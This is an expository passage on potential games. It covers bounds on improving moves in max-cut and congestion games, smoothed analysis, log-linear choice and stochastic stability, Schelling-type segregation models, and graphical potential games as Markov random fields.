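With 100 drivers, delays proportional to use and ε equal to 10 per cent, each move lowers Φ by at least one part in 2,000. Even if Φ starts at a million times its minimum, the drivers stop within about 28,000 moves. This bound grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between Φ's starting value and its minimum, so very large delays add relatively few moves.

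The max-cut game does not meet these conditions. When we write it as a congestion game, agents choose from different sets of resources, and a second user raises the cost of a resource from 0 to *w*, so no factor *b* can bound the increase.

Skopalik and Vöcking proved that, in congestion games without such conditions, it is PLS-complete to find an arrangement where no agent can cut its cost by more than a factor *r*, for any fixed *r* above 1. Scheder and Tantow give a shorter proof. Their agents are the variables in a logical formula, and each chooses to be true or false. Each clause lists up to four conditions on the variables and fails if none is met, in which case every agent in the clause incurs its cost.

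The clauses have costs 1, 1 + *r*, (1 + *r*)² and so on, so each clause's cost is more than *r* times the total cost of all the lower-cost clauses. When an agent makes an improving move, the highest-cost clause that changes goes from unmet to met. The agent therefore cuts its cost by more than a factor *r*, even if all the lower-cost clauses are then unmet. Ignoring small gains does not help because every improving move in this game brings a large gain.

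### Slightly random weights

Agents in practice rarely follow the long sequences that theorists construct. One explanation comes from smoothed analysis, which Spielman and Teng developed to explain why a standard algorithm for linear programming is fast. It assumes that an adversary designs the graph and chooses the weights, but random noise then changes each weight slightly. In the max-cut game, each weight becomes an independent random number between −1 and 1, with a probability density of at most φ. If φ is ½, every value in that range is equally likely. The larger φ is, the more precisely the adversary can set the weights.

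Such noise would disrupt Michel and Scott's construction. The third agent in a level waits for the level below only because its two heavy edges have exactly the same weight. If noise makes the edge to the second agent slightly heavier, the third agent switches at once.

On graphs where agents have few neighbours, dividing the potential's range by its smallest drop gives a bound on the number of moves. If an agent with at most *k* neighbours switches, the potential changes by the sum of the agent's edge weights, each with a plus or minus sign. For any given signs, the probability that this lowers the potential by ε or less is at most φε. There are *n* agents and at most 2ᵏ choices of signs for each, so the probability that any improving move is this small is at most n2ᵏφε. If ε is 1/(φn²2ᵏ), this probability is at most 1/n. So with probability at least 1 − 1/n, every improving move lowers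 the potential by more than ε, and since the potential has a range of at most 2*m*, the agents make at most 2mφn²2ᵏ moves.

This bound is polynomial if *k* grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*. Elsässer and Tscheuschner proved a result of this kind in *Settling the complexity of local max-cut (almost) completely* (2010).

If some agents have many neighbours, 2ᵏ is too large. Etscheid and Röglin therefore added up the changes from two successive switches by the same agent. Edges to neighbours who have not moved in between cancel out, leaving fewer combinations to consider. Schwartzman (2023) uses this idea in *Local Max-Cut on Sparse Graphs* to prove a polynomial bound for graphs that are sparse everywhere, such as planar graphs, even if a few agents have very many neighbours.

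*Smoothed complexity of local Max-Cut and binary Max-CSP* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows that, on arbitrary graphs, a long run of moves with only tiny gains is very unlikely. If the gains in a run of *l* moves were independent, the probability that all of them were at most ε would be no more than (φε) to the power *l*. They are not independent, because the same weights appear in many of them, but every run of 5*n* moves contains enough gains that behave as if they were.

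Complete graphs, where all agents are neighbours, are at the other extreme. Angel, Bubeck, Peres and Wei (2016) found the first polynomial bound for them, proportional to φ⁵n^15.1. *Improving the smoothed complexity of FLIP for max cut problems* (Bibak, Carlson and Chandrasekaran, 2018) greatly improved this bound.

| Permitted moves and graph | Number of moves with random weights | Source |
|---|---|---|
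| One agent switches, complete graph | At most about φn^7.83 | *Improving the smoothed complexity of FLIP for max cut problems* |
| One agent switches, sparse graph | At most φ times a fixed power of *n* | Schwartzman |
| One agent switches, any graph | At most φn^O(√log n) | Chen and colleagues |
| Two agents swap between equal halves, complete graph | At most φn^O(log¹⁰ n) | Chen and colleagues |
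| Up to three agents switch together, specially built graph | Can reach 2^Ω(√n) | Michel and Scott |

In the table, O(…) means at most a constant times the expression in brackets, and Ω(…) means at least a constant times it. The bounds for arbitrary graphs and for swaps grow faster than every fixed power of *n*, but much more slowly than an exponential function. Schwartzman calls a polynomial bound for all graphs a major open problem.

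Noise does not always help. Michel and Scott's example (last row) has a very long sequence of moves even when the weights are uniformly random and the agents start on random sides. In some steps, three agents switch although moving just one of them would lower the potential more. The result leaves open whether the process is fast if agents always make the move that lowers the potential most.

### Weaker and stricter goals

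*Avoiding the Worst* (Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) studies a weaker condition than equilibrium, which requires only that no agent choose an action strictly worse for it than all its others. With two actions per agent, this is the same as an equilibrium, but with ten it allows an agent to choose its ninth best. In potential games, finding an arrangement that meets this condition is still PLS-complete for any fixed number of actions. This result covers games in which a circuit computes the payoffs, so an agent's payoff can depend on everyone else's actions in complicated ways. For one class of games on graphs, a randomised method finds such an arrangement in polynomial time, although deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete.

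The problem also becomes easier if some agents are allowed to do badly. Suppose we want a share α of the agents to choose from the top share β of their actions. If everyone picks an action at random, each agent has at least a β chance of picking one of these top actions, so on average at least a share β of agents do. Ahunbay and colleagues give a randomised polynomial-time method for when α is at most β, and show that the problem is NP-hard in general games when α is larger. With ten actions per agent, it is therefore easy to find an arrangement where 90 per cent of agents avoid their worst action, but hard to find one where all of them do.

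A perfect equilibrium is an equilibrium that remains reasonable when agents make mistakes with very small probability. Suppose two agents each get a payoff of 1 if both choose A and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B is an equilibrium, because neither gains by switching alone. It is not perfect, because A is the better choice if there is any chance that the other agent will choose A by mistake. The definition of a proper equilibrium adds the assumption that mistakes are less likely when they reduce an agent's payoff more.

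Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games*, prove that finding a pure equilibrium of either kind is PLS-complete, so it is essentially no harder than finding any pure equilibrium. They also give a polynomial-time method for finding a perfect equilibrium when all agents travel between the same two nodes. However, in some potential games, agents who always make their best move reach an equilibrium quickly but need exponentially many moves to reach a perfect one, and in others the reverse is true.

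## Which equilibrium agents reach when they sometimes err

On the ring of eight, B B R R B B R R and B B B B R R R R are both equilibria, and the lemma about minimisers gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. If agents occasionally make mistakes, they eventually leave every equilibrium, and the question becomes where they spend most of their time.

### Log-linear choice

The usual model of such mistakes is log-linear choice, also called the logit rule. At each step, one randomly chosen agent reconsiders its action while the others keep theirs. It chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(−β × the cost of that action). At β = 0, all actions are equally likely. As β grows, the probability of a mistake falls towards zero, and it falls fastest for the mistakes that raise the agent's cost most. If two actions differ in cost by 1, the agent chooses the lower-cost one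 88 per cent of the time when β is 2 and 99.3 per cent when β is 5.

Suppose the game has an exact potential Φ, and arrangements *a* and *b* differ only in agent *i*'s action. With *n* agents, the probability of going from *a* to *b* in one step is

P(*a* → *b*) = (1/n) × exp(−βcᵢ(*b*)) / Zᵢ,

where Zᵢ is the sum of exp(−βcᵢ) over all of *i*'s actions. Zᵢ depends only on what the others do, so it is the same at *a* and at *b* and cancels when we compare the two directions:

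P(*a* → *b*) / P(*b* → *a*) = exp(−β[cᵢ(*b*) − cᵢ(*a*)]) = exp(−β[Φ(*b*) − Φ(*a*)]).

Now suppose that the probability π(*a*) of finding the agents at *a* is proportional to exp(−βΦ(*a*)). Then

π(*a*)P(*a* → *b*) = π(*b*)P(*b* → *a*).

This equation is called detailed balance. Moves from *a* to *b* are as frequent as moves from *b* to *a*, so the probabilities stay the same from one step to the next. Agents can get from any arrangement to any other, and they sometimes stay put. Only one distribution therefore has this property, and play approaches it from every starting point. Physicists call it the Gibbs distribution. *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games* (2012) notes that log-linear play in a potential game is the same process as Glauber dynamics, a standard model in physics.

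The argument also covers jumps and swaps, as long as agents are as likely to consider a move as its reverse. Suppose chance picks two agents on a ring, and they swap with probability 1/(1 + exp(βΔ)), where Δ is the change in their joint cost. Δ is always half the change in the number of unlike edges, so Φ is half that number. With four red and four blue agents, the ring of eight has 70 colour patterns:

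| Unlike edges | Number of patterns | Long-run share, β = 0 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 11% | 60% | 97% |
| 4 | 36 | 51% | 37% | 3% |
| 6 | 24 | 34% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 8 | 2 | 3% | under 0.1% | 0% |

Agents no longer get stuck at B B R R B B R R. The first swap on the way out leaves both swappers' costs unchanged, so they make it half the time they get the chance. But β has to be fairly large before the minimisers dominate, because patterns with four unlike edges are more than four times as numerous as the minimisers.

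### Stochastic stability

An arrangement is stochastically stable if its long-run probability does not tend to zero as β grows without limit. Under the Gibbs distribution, the ratio of the probability of *b* to that of *a* is exp(−β[Φ(*b*) − Φ(*a*)]), which tends to zero if Φ(*b*) is larger than Φ(*a*). So in a game with an exact potential, the stochastically stable arrangements are the global minimisers of Φ, as *Path to Stochastic Stability* (2018) restates. If there are several, they are equally likely.

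The potential minimiser may be worse for every agent than another equilibrium. Suppose two agents each choose between an old and a new technology. The old one gives an agent 2 whatever the other does. The new one gives each agent 3 if both choose it, but 0 to an agent who chooses it alone. If Φ is 0 when both choose the old technology, it is 2 when only one does and 1 when neither does. Agents who rarely err therefore spend nearly all their time using the old technology, although both would be better off if they both used the new one.

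The old technology is risk-dominant, meaning that it is the better choice when the other player picks between the two technologies by tossing a coin. It gives a payoff of 2, while the new technology gives 1½ on average. *Stochastic stability in spatial games* gives a two-action example on a graph where the stochastically stable outcome is also for everyone to choose the risk-dominant action.

Which equilibrium agents reach depends on how likely each mistake is. A single mistake is enough to leave either equilibrium, so both would be stochastically stable if all mistakes were equally likely. Under log-linear choice, mistakes that lose more payoff are less likely. An agent loses 1 in payoff by abandoning the new technology and 2 by abandoning the old one, so the second mistake is much rarer.

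### Young's ring

Zhang's *Residential segregation in an all-integrationist world* (2004) credits Peyton Young's book *Individual Strategy and Social Structure* (1998) with first pointing out that these methods apply to Schelling's model. Young's agents live on a ring and are content if at least one of their two neighbours is like them. They normally trade places only to become better off but occasionally trade without a gain or at a loss.

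At B B R R B B R R, everyone is content. The two swaps described earlier lead from there to full segregation, and only the first is a mistake. The first swap leaves both swappers content but isolates a blue agent, who gains from the second swap. Leaving full segregation is harder, because an agent has to leave a block of its own type and become isolated. When mistakes are rare, this difference makes the fully segregated arrangements the stochastically stable ones.

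*Stochastic Stability in Schelling's Segregation Model with Markovian Asynchronous Update* (2018) proves that the stochastically stable arrangements remain maximally segregated when the choice of who moves next depends on who moved last. But a scheduler that chooses who moves next in response to events can keep the agents from ever reaching full segregation, even if it is reasonably fair.

### A city where everyone wants an even mix

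In 1990, between 2.5 and 6 per cent of Black residents in eight US metropolitan areas lived in census tracts that were 40 to 60 per cent Black. A much larger share told surveys that they wanted an even mix. In Zhang's model, such a gap can arise even if everyone wants to live in a mixed neighbourhood.

Two types of agent fill a square grid with opposite borders joined, and each agent has 2*n* neighbours. If *x* of them are like the agent, its utility is

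u(x) = Zx/n if x ≤ n,

u(x) = 2Z − M − (Z − M)x/n if x > n,

with Z > M > 0. Utility rises from 0, when all neighbours are unlike the agent, to a peak of *Z* at an even mix. It then falls to *M* when all neighbours are like the agent. Agents would therefore rather be in the majority than in the minority, though they like neither as much as an even mix.

At each step, two agents from different neighbourhoods meet at random and may swap homes. One can compensate the other, so their decision depends only on their joint utility and follows the log-linear rule. In the strategic swap games, both agents had to gain from a swap.

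Zhang finds the potential by working through two kinds of swap. A single identity covers both:

u(2n − x) − u(x) = M(n − x)/n, for every x.

Suppose a red agent with *a* like neighbours swaps with a blue agent with *b*. Afterwards the red agent has 2n − *b* like neighbours and the blue agent has 2n − *a*. Applying the identity to *a* and to *b* gives a joint gain of M(2n − *a* − *b*)/n. The number of unlike edges falls by 2(2n − *a* − *b*), so Φ, which is (M/2n) times that number, falls by exactly the joint gain. In the long run, agents who rarely err therefore occupy the arrangements with the fewest unlike edges.

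The peak *Z* cancels when two agents swap homes, because a home with an even mix around it has an even mix for whoever lives there. This leaves only *M*, the advantage of having only like neighbours over having none. If *M* were zero, every arrangement would be equally likely in the long run, however much agents liked an even mix.

The cancellation also explains why agents rarely manage to move to a more mixed neighbourhood. With *Z* = 1 and *M* = 0.6, a white agent gains 0.16 by moving from a neighbourhood that is 80 per cent white to one that is 60 per cent white. But its black partner goes from 40 per cent black neighbours to 20 per cent, and loses 0.4. At β = 10, they would make this swap only about 8 per cent of the time.

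Zhang simulated the model with these values of *Z*, *M* and β on a 100 by 100 grid with eight neighbours per agent. The agents started on a checkerboard, where everyone has four like neighbours and the highest possible utility, 1. Two agents who swap keep that utility, so they swap half the time they meet, but their old and new neighbours no longer have an even mix. Segregation grew until the two types were almost completely separate. The checkerboard has 20,000 unlike edges and a total utility of 10,000, compared with 600 unlike edges and a total utility of 6,120 when the types occupy two solid bands.

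Zhang measured how long the potential took to fall below a fixed cut-off from random starts. It never did so when β was below 2, but it always did so fairly quickly when β was 4, and raising β beyond 40 made little difference. The fall took less than half as long when agents had eight neighbours as when they had four, and slightly less time again when they had twelve. With few neighbours, many agents are in the same situation, so two who meet at random are less likely to have anything to gain. Larger neighbourhoods speed up segregation only while they are small relative to the city, because moving would change nothing if the whole city were one neighbourhood.

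### Moving alone into an empty home

Grauwin, Goffette-Nagot and Jensen (2012), in *Dynamic models of residential segregation*, extend the approach to agents who move alone into empty homes, and to many more utility functions. Their city consists of separate blocks, and all agents in a block are neighbours. An exact potential exists if the two types affect each other equally. That is, when a red agent and a blue agent have the same numbers of red and blue neighbours, one more blue neighbour must change the red agent's utility by as much as one more red neighbour changes the blue agent's.

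Under this condition, Rosenthal's construction works for two types, because the sum of the agents' utilities on arrival in a block doesn't depend on the order in which they arrive. Φ is the negative of the total of these sums over all blocks. Utilities that depend only on the number of like neighbours always satisfy the condition, because unlike neighbours then have no effect.

If utility is linear in the numbers of red and blue neighbours, Φ is half the total cost, as in other games where payoffs add up over pairs. In the long run, agents then reach arrangements with the highest possible total utility. Grauwin and colleagues prove that only these linear utilities make the potential proportional to the total cost.

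Under Schelling's rule, an agent has utility 1 if at least half its neighbours are like it and 0 otherwise. If the majority in a block arrives first, its members have utility 1 on arrival and members of the minority have 0. Φ is therefore, up to a constant, the number of agents who are in the minority in their block. If each type has *N* agents, this number equals N(1 − D), where *D* is the dissimilarity index, a standard measure of segregation. *D* is 0 when all blocks have the same mix and 1 when no block contains both types.

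Grauwin and colleagues argue that segregation lowers total utility in this case too, because everyone in an evenly split block is content. But their own definition does not count an agent as its own neighbour, so each agent in such a block has one more unlike neighbour than like neighbours, and its utility is 0.

Minimising the potential Φ can reduce total utility when agents like an even mix best and get utility *m* when all their neighbours are like them. Suppose *m* = ½ and there are two full blocks of 25 homes. If one block has 13 red and 12 blue agents and the other has the reverse, total utility is 48. If the types separate completely, everyone gets ½ and the total is 25. Yet Φ is 6.5 lower after separation, so agents who rarely err end up separated. This happens because Φ reflects each mover's gain at the moment it moved but not its neighbours' losses. Separation lowers Φ whenever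 *m* is positive, but it raises total utility only if *m* is above 24/25.

A planner could charge movers for a fraction α of the net harm they do to others, and pay them the same fraction of any net benefit. The potential then becomes (1 − α)Φ + αC, where *C* is total cost. In the example, the even split has the lower value when α exceeds 6.5/29.5, or about 22 per cent.

These results rely on separate blocks. If each agent has its own overlapping neighbourhood and moves alone into empty homes, only linear utilities have an exact potential. Grauwin and colleagues therefore compared the two cases by simulation, using 25-home neighbourhoods in a city of 900 homes. With *m* = ½, on average 85 per cent of the agents in the eight homes nearest to an agent shared its colour when blocks were separate, and 92 per cent did when neighbourhoods overlapped. For the nearest 108 homes, the figures were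 60 and 81 per cent. Each separate block becomes a single colour, but red and blue blocks remain scattered across the city, whereas overlapping neighbourhoods produce large single-colour areas.

### How long the long run is

The mixing time of a process is the number of steps it needs to come close to its long-run distribution from any start, and it can be very large. Suppose twenty conformists are all neighbours of one another, and each one's cost is the number of neighbours who act differently. By symmetry, everyone choosing A and everyone choosing B are equally likely in the long run. To move between these two states, the agents must pass through an arrangement in which ten choose A and ten choose B, so that 100 edges join agents who differ. At β = ½, all 184,756 such arrangements together are about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ times as likely as everyone choosing A. The agents therefore switch between the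 two states less than once in 10¹⁶ steps on average.

If the same twenty agents live on a ring, they can switch one after another along it, so at most two edges join agents who differ at any time. The height of the barrier between equilibria depends on the graph, and the time it takes to cross rises exponentially with β. With a larger β, play favours the minimiser and is spread over fewer arrangements, but the minimiser is harder to reach.

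No choice of β avoids this problem in every game. If log-linear play always approached its long-run distribution quickly, even for large β, agents in the max-cut game would soon solve the NP-hard problem of finding the largest cut. In practice, the arrangements where agents linger before they get close to the long-run distribution may matter more than the distribution itself. *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games* studies such arrangements.

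### When several agents move at once

The detailed-balance argument assumes that agents move one at a time. In *The logit-response dynamics*, Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010) characterise the stochastically stable arrangements when any group may revise together, with each agent responding to what the others were doing before the step. The waste of a step is the total payoff by which the revising agents' new choices fall short of their best responses to that earlier arrangement. The stochastically stable arrangements are those that agents can reach from all the others with the least total waste.

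Penna (2015), in *The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics*, shows how much this matters when jobs choose between identical machines and want a low load. Suppose two of three equal jobs are on the first machine and one is on the second. Either of the two could move without waste, since it would share a machine with one other job either way. If both move at once, all three end up on the second machine. Any group of jobs can then move to the empty first machine without waste, so the jobs can reach every arrangement. Every arrangement is therefore stochastically stable, including those with all jobs on one machine, which are not equilibria.

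With *m* machines and many jobs, the highest load in a stochastically stable arrangement can be almost *m* times the optimum. If only one job moves at a time, the ratio is at most 3/2 however many machines there are. For equilibria in general, the bound is 2 − 2/(m + 1), which exceeds 3/2 when there are more than three machines.

Simultaneous moves do less harm when agents want to share. If all agents connect the same two nodes through parallel edges, and those using the same edge split its cost, Penna proves that they still settle on the cheapest edge, provided it is unique. In the earlier example with edges of cost 1 and *n*, agents who occasionally make mistakes therefore do not settle on the equilibrium that costs *n* times the optimum.

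Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2016), in *On the convergence of logit-response to (strict) Nash equilibria*, call the selection of potential minimisers "a knife-edge result". They prove a weaker result that holds much more widely. Suppose best replies by one agent at a time can lead from every arrangement to a strict equilibrium, where every agent would lose by changing its action. Then only strict equilibria are stochastically stable, whichever groups may revise together, as long as each agent sometimes revises alone. The result does not determine which strict equilibrium agents reach.

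### Why a weaker potential is not enough

Even if agents move one at a time, the equilibrium that minimises a weighted potential can differ from the one where they spend most of their time. Suppose two agents want to match on A or B. When both choose A, switching would lower the first agent's payoff by 6 and the second's by 2. When both choose B, the losses would be 3 and 2½. With weights of 1 and 2, the game has a potential that is minimised when both choose A, where it is 0, compared with 1 when both choose B. But the smallest loss from a mistake that leads away from A is 2, while the smallest from one that leads away from B is 2½. As mistakes become rare, the agents therefore spend almost all their time at B.

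The potential Φ counts the second agent's costs double, but both agents respond to their own costs with the same β. The second agent therefore responds to changes in Φ as if its β were half as large. Similarly, conformists who care about the share of their neighbours who disagree with them are weighted by degree, so those with many neighbours respond less reliably to a given change in Φ.

Candogan and colleagues show that when a game is close to an exact potential game, the potential game's Gibbs distribution approximates long-run play. This is not guaranteed for a game with only a generalised ordinal potential, because that potential need not reflect how much players gain by changing strategy.

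*Priority Coordination Games* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) studies vehicles at a junction without signals. Each vehicle announces a priority level, and those with higher levels go first. A fixed rule breaks ties. The graph joins vehicles whose paths cross, and a vehicle's cost is the number of neighbours that go before it. Raising its level never increases a vehicle's cost, so every improving move raises a level. The negative of the sum of all levels is therefore a generalised ordinal potential, and with *N* vehicles and *K* levels, improving moves end after at most N(K − 1) steps.

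Suppose vehicles 0 and 1 each choose a low or high level. The vehicle with the higher level goes first, and vehicle 0 goes first in a tie. If both are low, vehicle 1 gains 1 by switching to high, and vehicle 0 then gains 1 by doing the same. Vehicle 1 now waits at either level, so it loses nothing by switching back to low. Vehicle 0 then goes first at either level, so it also loses nothing by switching back. The gains from these four moves add up to 2 instead of zero, so there is no exact potential.

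Under log-linear choice, agents who are indifferent pick either level with equal probability. We can work out how often each arrangement occurs as β grows without limit:

| Vehicle 0 | Vehicle 1 | Long-run share | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | 50% | yes |
| high | low | 30% | yes |
| low | low | 10% | no |
| low | high | 10% | no |

The vehicles spend a fifth of their time outside equilibrium, even though they no longer make mistakes that lower their payoffs and every sequence of improving moves ends. Detailed balance fails because play cycles through the four arrangements more often in one direction than the other.

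Lin and colleagues connect this circulation to the harmonic part of the game, which no potential can represent. When β is close to zero, the long-run distribution is approximately the Gibbs distribution of the potential part, and the harmonic part determines how strongly play circulates. In their example, eight vehicles each cross the paths of four others, and the harmonic part makes up a fifth of the incentives, measured by the sum of squared gains. With three levels, the share of time spent in equilibrium rises with β but is still only about 65 per cent at β = 8.

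A fee on high priority would not remove the harmonic part, and even a tiny fee leaves the game without a pure equilibrium. With two vehicles, a vehicle gained nothing by switching back to low priority before the fee, but now it saves the fee by doing so, which completes an improvement cycle.

### Markov random fields

We can also use the Gibbs distribution to find what form an exact potential can take on a graph. If each agent's cost depends only on its own action and those of its neighbours, then under log-linear choice the probabilities of its next choice depend only on its neighbours' actions. Babichenko and Tamuz (2014), in *Graphical Potential Games*, prove that under the Gibbs distribution, once we know the actions of an agent's neighbours, the actions of everyone else give no further information about its own. Statisticians call such a distribution a Markov random field. Ortiz (2018),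 in *Graphical Potential Games*, independently reaches a similar characterisation and notes that when agents take turns making noisy choices, their play is equivalent to the Gibbs sampler, a standard method for drawing samples from these distributions.

By the Hammersley–Clifford theorem, if every arrangement has positive probability, the logarithm of a Markov random field's probability is a sum of terms, one for each group of mutual neighbours that cannot be enlarged. Here that logarithm is −βΦ plus a constant, so Φ is also such a sum. On a tree, a ring of four or more nodes, or a grid with four neighbours per node, no three agents are all neighbours, so these groups are pairs. Every exact potential for a game of this kind on these graphs is therefore a sum of terms, one for each edge.

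Babichenko and Tamuz use this decomposition to bound how many times a single agent moves when agents make only improving moves. Under mild conditions on the payoffs, the bound does not depend on the number of agents on graphs such as grids, where the number of nodes within a given distance grows slowly as that distance increases.
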